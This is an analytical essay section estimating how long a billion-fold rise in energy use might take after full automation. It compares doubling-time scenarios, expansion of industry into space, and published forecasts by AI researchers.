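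*Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?* (Tomaswick, 2026) reports an estimate by Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, that one gigawatt of orbital data centers would need about 12,000 tonnes of launches a year. That would take 2.3 Starship flights a week, or 10 to 13 flights of SpaceX's smaller Falcon 9. The larger plans depend on Starship, which is still under development and has not yet flown cheaply and often.

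Public opposition could also limit the number of satellites. An expert quoted in CBS News' *Would filling space with orbital data centers ruin the night sky?* warned that orbital data centres "would be visible from everybody's backyard."

Even if these projects succeeded, they would not create a self-sufficient industry in space. The satellites would be built entirely on Earth, so they would have no closure, and they would use their power for computing instead of making more satellites. SpaceX has asked to move old satellites into parking orbits instead of burning them up, which would keep their metal in space, but the regulator has postponed a decision for lack of information.

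Data centres could still help by paying for cheap rockets. Metzger and colleagues estimate that putting enough mass into low orbit to land a 100-tonne seed on the Moon would have cost $4 billion at older launch prices. At $100 per kilogram, it would cost $40 million. The factory itself is much further from being ready. When they wrote their paper, NASA's field tests of chemical plants for lunar soil had taken place on a volcano in Hawaii and covered only basic oxygen production.

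## How long the whole ramp-up takes, and what forecasters say

Thirty doublings of energy use would take between 12 and 80 years from full automation, depending mainly on how quickly industry keeps doubling after a slow start. The table shows how the total adds up in four cases, with all times in years.

| Case | First doubling | Second doubling | Other 28 doublings | Time to 1,000 times | Time to a billion times |
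|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen technology | 4.3 | 2.3 | 33.6 | 16 | 40 |
| Better use of existing methods | 4.3 | 2.3 | 14.0 | 11 | 21 |
| Steadily improving technology | 4.3 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 11 | 12 |
| Growth of 30% a year throughout | 2.6 | 2.6 | 74.0 | 26 | 79 |

In the top three rows, the first two doublings come from Binder's model of the transition in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. That model covers American utilities, so using it here assumes that the United States is typical of the world.

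With frozen technology, each later doubling takes 1.2 years, which is Binder's estimate for an economy that reinvests everything but faces construction lags and costlier raw materials. The second row uses six months, the middle of the four-to-eight-month range in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. In the third row, the third doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time than the last, until the doubling time reaches 16 days, which is Binder's estimate for his solar power system. The last row uses Open Philanthropy's threshold for explosive growth.

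Growth of 30% a year is fastest at first, but the frozen-technology economy catches up at the third doubling. The second and third rows both reach a thousand-fold increase in about 11 years. The remaining twenty doublings take ten years with existing methods, but little more than one year if technology keeps improving.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

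| Case | Changed assumption | Old total (years) | New total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen technology | People reinvest about half of net output, so later doublings take 2.2 years | 40 | 68 |
| Frozen technology | Industry gives up fossil fuels, so later doublings take two years | 40 | 63 |
| Better use of existing methods | People reinvest about half of net output, so later doublings take 11 months | 21 | 32 |
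| Better use of existing methods | Later doublings take four months, or eight | 21 | 16 or 25 |
| Steadily improving technology | Each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, instead of 20% | 12 | 22 |
| Steadily improving technology | No doubling ever takes less than six months | 12 | 22 |
| Growth of 30% a year | Growth is 20% a year | 79 | 114 |

Reinvestment makes the biggest difference in the first two cases. The original totals assume that people save half of output during the first two doublings and then reinvest everything, which would be an extreme change. If consumption stays at today's level, the savings rate in Binder's model still takes two years to pass 60% and four to approach 90%, and he doubts that any real economy would hold consumption down for so long. With Binder's more optimistic figure of 20 months per doubling at half reinvestment, the total would be 53 years.

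Low saving slows the ramp-up less at the start. If people consumed four-fifths of GDP, energy output would still double in under six years, before allowing for construction lags.

The 40-year total is also based on the 2017 energy mix, although Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown several-fold. He expects that an economy without fossil fuels, at today's production costs, would take closer to two years than one to double. So the ramp-up could take longer than 40 years if technology never improves.

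If technology does improve steadily, the first two doublings take 6.6 of the 12 years. With a construction lag of one year instead of six months, they would take 8.4 years, and the total would be about 14. The shortest doubling time that industry could reach matters much less. Davidson and MacAskill discuss weekly doublings on Forethought's podcast, but lowering the minimum from 16 days to a week would save less than four months.

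### The wait before full automation

These totals leave out the time between cognitive and full automation. Cotra expects AI to take over most physical production within one or two years. In a debate with Cotra, Lee expected 10 to 20 years between a working robot and affordable mass production. Adding these delays gives 41 to 60 years with frozen technology and 13 to 32 with steadily improving technology. The upper figures count some time twice, because Binder's model already includes the years needed to build tens of millions of robots from almost none.

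Davidson and Hadshar are more optimistic about this period, arguing in a summary of *The industrial explosion* that the ten-fold gain from AI-directed human labour could come within a few years. If energy use grew as fast, it would double more than three times before full automation, which would save nearly eight years in the frozen-technology case. But in Binder's model even a fully automated economy takes about four years to double its energy supply, and human crews directed by AI would probably not be faster.

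### The move into space

Only about ten of the doublings can happen on Earth. The totals so far assume that industry then moves into space without a pause and grows as fast there as it did on Earth.

Suppose industry waits until the Earth is full before landing a million-tonne seed factory with 17 gigawatts of power on the Moon. Space industry would then need about 20 doublings to match industry on Earth, and total energy use would hardly grow in the meantime. Each doubling that space industry completes before the Earth is full shortens this pause by one doubling.

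Growth in space could also be slower. The three plans for space industry described earlier have doubling times of eight months to two years. The table applies those speeds to the last twenty doublings without a pause, and shows the effect of the 20-doubling pause separately. All figures are years from full automation to a billion-fold increase in energy use.

| Case | Same speed as on Earth | Same speed, after a 20-doubling pause | Eight months per doubling in space | Two years per doubling in space |
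|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen technology | 40 | 64 | 30 | 56 |
| Better use of existing methods | 21 | 31 | 24 | 51 |
| Steadily improving technology | 12 | 15 | 24 | 51 |
| Growth of 30% a year | 79 | 132 | 40 | 66 |

For steadily improving technology, the pause assumes that the doubling time stays at about two months until growth resumes.

If space industry doubled only every two years, the top three cases would all take 51 to 56 years, no matter how fast industry had grown on Earth. The 12-year total therefore depends on space industry growing far faster than in any of the three plans.

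### The 2023 dialogue on a thousand-fold increase

Published forecasts of energy use mostly stop at a thousand-fold increase. The best-known ones come from a written discussion in 2023 between Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of Epoch. Habryka, in *AI Timelines*, asked them for two dates:

- the year in which AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs
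- the year in which humanity or its descendants would use 1,000 times as much energy as in 2023

Kokotajlo's median forecast was that AI would be able to do remote jobs in four years, while Cotra's was 13 years and Erdil's was 40. These forecasts come close to the date of cognitive automation, but firms might take longer to adopt the AI. The forecasts for the energy question also include the time it takes energy use to double ten times. They don't cover how fast industry could grow in space, because ten doublings are about as many as the Earth can support.

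Erdil's median for a thousand-fold increase in energy use was 2177, according to *AI Timelines*. That is more than a century after his median for remote jobs, but much of the gap comes from doubt about when AI would arrive. He saw a one-third chance that AI would take more than 75 years and a one-fifth chance that it would take more than 175, so his chance of AI arriving by 2177 was between two-thirds and four-fifths. If the energy increase requires AI, a 50% chance of reaching it by 2177 means a chance of roughly 63–75% in the cases where AI arrives by then, which leaves some doubt about the ramp-up too.

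His main reason was a general distrust of arguments with extreme conclusions. He thought people could tell equally compelling stories for and against a thousand-fold increase within 10 or 20 years. Another participant answered that models and debate were better guides than a sense that a conclusion was too wild. They then agreed to discuss remote jobs instead, so the three never compared their estimates of factory building, mining or reinvestment.

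Kokotajlo appeared to expect the thousand-fold increase about four years after AI could do remote jobs. When a reader asked why it would take that long, he replied that AI would probably be able to do nearly all jobs, including physical ones, within a year of mastering remote work, and possibly within a month, but that replacing human workers would take longer.

Ten doublings in four years average less than five months each, and those four years include the time needed to build the first robots. In Binder's model, the first doubling takes longer than four years. Kokotajlo's forecast therefore holds only if AI finds a much faster way to build industry than making more of today's machines.

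The participants later updated their forecasts for AI, but not for energy. Erdil shortened his median for remote jobs from 40 years to 30, partly because AI companies' revenue was growing faster than he had expected. Cotra also moved her forecast substantially earlier. AI systems were improving almost twice as fast as she had predicted on tests of how well they carry out long tasks. Kokotajlo kept his median of 2027 at that time, but Rodriguez, who interviewed him afterward, reports a median of 2029 and a 10–20% chance of a long plateau in AI progress.

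If AI arrives earlier, the whole ramp-up happens earlier but doesn't get shorter. Faster progress might also shorten it if more capable AI designed better factories, but none of the three updates includes an estimate of how much.

### Less than 0.1%, or a Dyson sphere in five years

Readers of the dialogue disagreed even more. One put the probability of a thousand-fold increase within 10 to 20 years below 0.1%. He pointed out that the last ten-fold increase had taken about a century. At a thousand times today's use, known fossil fuel reserves would last less than three months and known uranium a year or two. He also argued that a power station takes five to ten years to build, and that AI could build more stations at once but could hardly build each one faster.

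The fuel argument doesn't apply to solar power, but slow construction would be a serious obstacle. Projects that take five to ten years to build have average lags of about two and a half to five years. If industry could grow at 0.8 a year without lags, but all new capital were as slow to build as a power station, the lag equation gives a doubling time of 2.0 to 2.9 years, and a thousand-fold increase would take 20 to 29 years. That is probably too pessimistic, because solar farms and most factories are much quicker to build than large power stations.

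Counting backwards from 2043, twenty years after the dialogue, is another way to test his probability. A thousand-fold increase by then would require full automation by about 2027 with frozen technology, or by about 2032 in the two faster cases. People would also have to cover most of the land and sea with solar film or accept dangerous warming, and most governments would probably resist both. The increase is therefore unlikely by 2043, but a probability below one in a thousand seems too low given that Cotra expects AI to outperform human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s.

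A second reader strongly disagreed, and thought large-scale fusion or even Dyson spheres were plausible within five years of AGI unless policy or coordination held growth back. He imagined a million superintelligences directing an obedient country and designing an economy that grew much faster than today's. A third reader suggested how such growth might start, noting that fruit flies can double their mass every two days and that small things can assemble into large ones.

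This is far faster than the 12-year case, in which the first two doublings take 6.6 years and even the last 28 take 5.4. A swarm that captured all of the Sun's light would need 14 more doublings after the billion-fold increase, or about seven months at 16 days each. To finish within five years, a superintelligence would have to avoid the slow start, perhaps with biological machines or nanotechnology that could multiply without today's steelworks and machine tools. That might be possible, but nobody has shown how such machines would build solar collectors in space.

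One reader objected that AI has no hands, so people, who need food, sleep and training, would have to build the first factories and then use those to build better ones. He estimated that the Manhattan Project would have needed about four years even with a complete blueprint for the bomb. His argument is strongest before full automation and weakens once robots can build factories. Even then, each generation of factories has to be built before it can build the next, which is also why Binder's first doubling takes so long.

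### Being able to build a Dyson sphere

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040 of an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano*. These are not the odds that a Dyson sphere will exist by those dates, as the prediction market *When we will have an AI capable of building a Dyson Sphere?* makes clear.

Traders in that market, who bet with play money, put the chance at 8% by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 40% by 2040 when the page recorded their odds. Their odds for 2040 matched Christiano's, but their odds for 2030 were about half his. The market is weak evidence even about AI's abilities, because it had only 48 traders and its creator planned to judge the result by the spirit of the question.

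The milestone is also vague about how much help the AI would have from people and industry. An AI might be able to design and direct the whole project but still need decades to build it. Someone else might call an AI capable only once it controlled enough factories and rockets to begin, and then part of the ramp-up would already be over.

Carl Shulman, a researcher interviewed in *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* (2023), is often named as an early supporter of very fast growth. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder groups him with Davidson and Hadshar as people who expect much more radical change than most economists do. Even at 5% growth a year, energy use would take about 426 years to increase a billion-fold. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about whether machines will replace workers throughout industry and whether people will reinvest what the machines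 make.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The most aggressive published estimates of the ramp-up itself come from Davidson and Hadshar. *The industrial explosion* assumes that the first doubling takes about a year and that the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings. They don't calculate a total for the thirty doublings in a billion-fold increase, but these assumptions imply about two and a half to eight years if no doubling takes less than a week.

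Those totals are lower than the 12 years above, largely because the first doublings are faster. Davidson and Hadshar count robots, which are still rare, whereas Binder counts energy, which an enormous industry already supplies. Doubling a few million robots takes far less steel and construction than doubling the world's power supply. Binder's slower start is the better guide for forecasting energy use, because if robots doubled every year while energy took more than four years to double, the robots would eventually run short of power and materials.

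More recently, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put AGI after 2045 but expected the economy to double every year or two once it arrived. If energy use kept pace throughout, a thousand-fold increase would take 10 to 20 years and a billion-fold increase 30 to 60, which is close to Binder's range. Besiroglu, however, said in the podcast that "intelligence explosion" is as unhelpful a name as "horsepower explosion" would be for the Industrial Revolution.

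This central expectation is hard to reconcile with Erdil's two medians from 2023, which were a century apart. He may have changed his mind about growth, or his earlier median may have reflected the chance that growth would never become so fast. A forecast of economic growth also may not apply to energy use, because output could grow through better services or more efficient machines.

In *AI in 2040*, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman, also at Epoch AI, discuss slower growth, of 10% a year, and joke that economists will call them insane for it. At that rate, a thousand-fold increase would take 73 years. But 10% could be a temporary rate during automation, on the way to much faster growth.

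Binder's forecast assumes that governments won't stop the expansion. According to Forethought's summary of its interview with him, the doubling time would stay at about a year even under heavy regulation. That is plausible if the rules make factories slower or more expensive to build, but not if they limit the number of factories or energy use. Forecasters who expect such limits would predict a much longer ramp-up from the same industrial data.

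People also disagree about how much chip production would limit growth. In a comment on *AI Industrial Takeoff*, one reader suspected that many people see slow growth in chip production as the main obstacle to an industrial explosion, though he thought it unlikely to prevent fast growth. The reply distinguished how fast industry can grow with today's factories from how fast it could grow once it had the right mix of factories. A chip shortage could lengthen the first doublings without changing the later ones much, because an economy can build extra chip factories in advance. If a shortage made each of the first two doublings take two years longer, the total would rise from 40 years to 44 with frozen technology, and from 12 to 16 with steadily improving technology.
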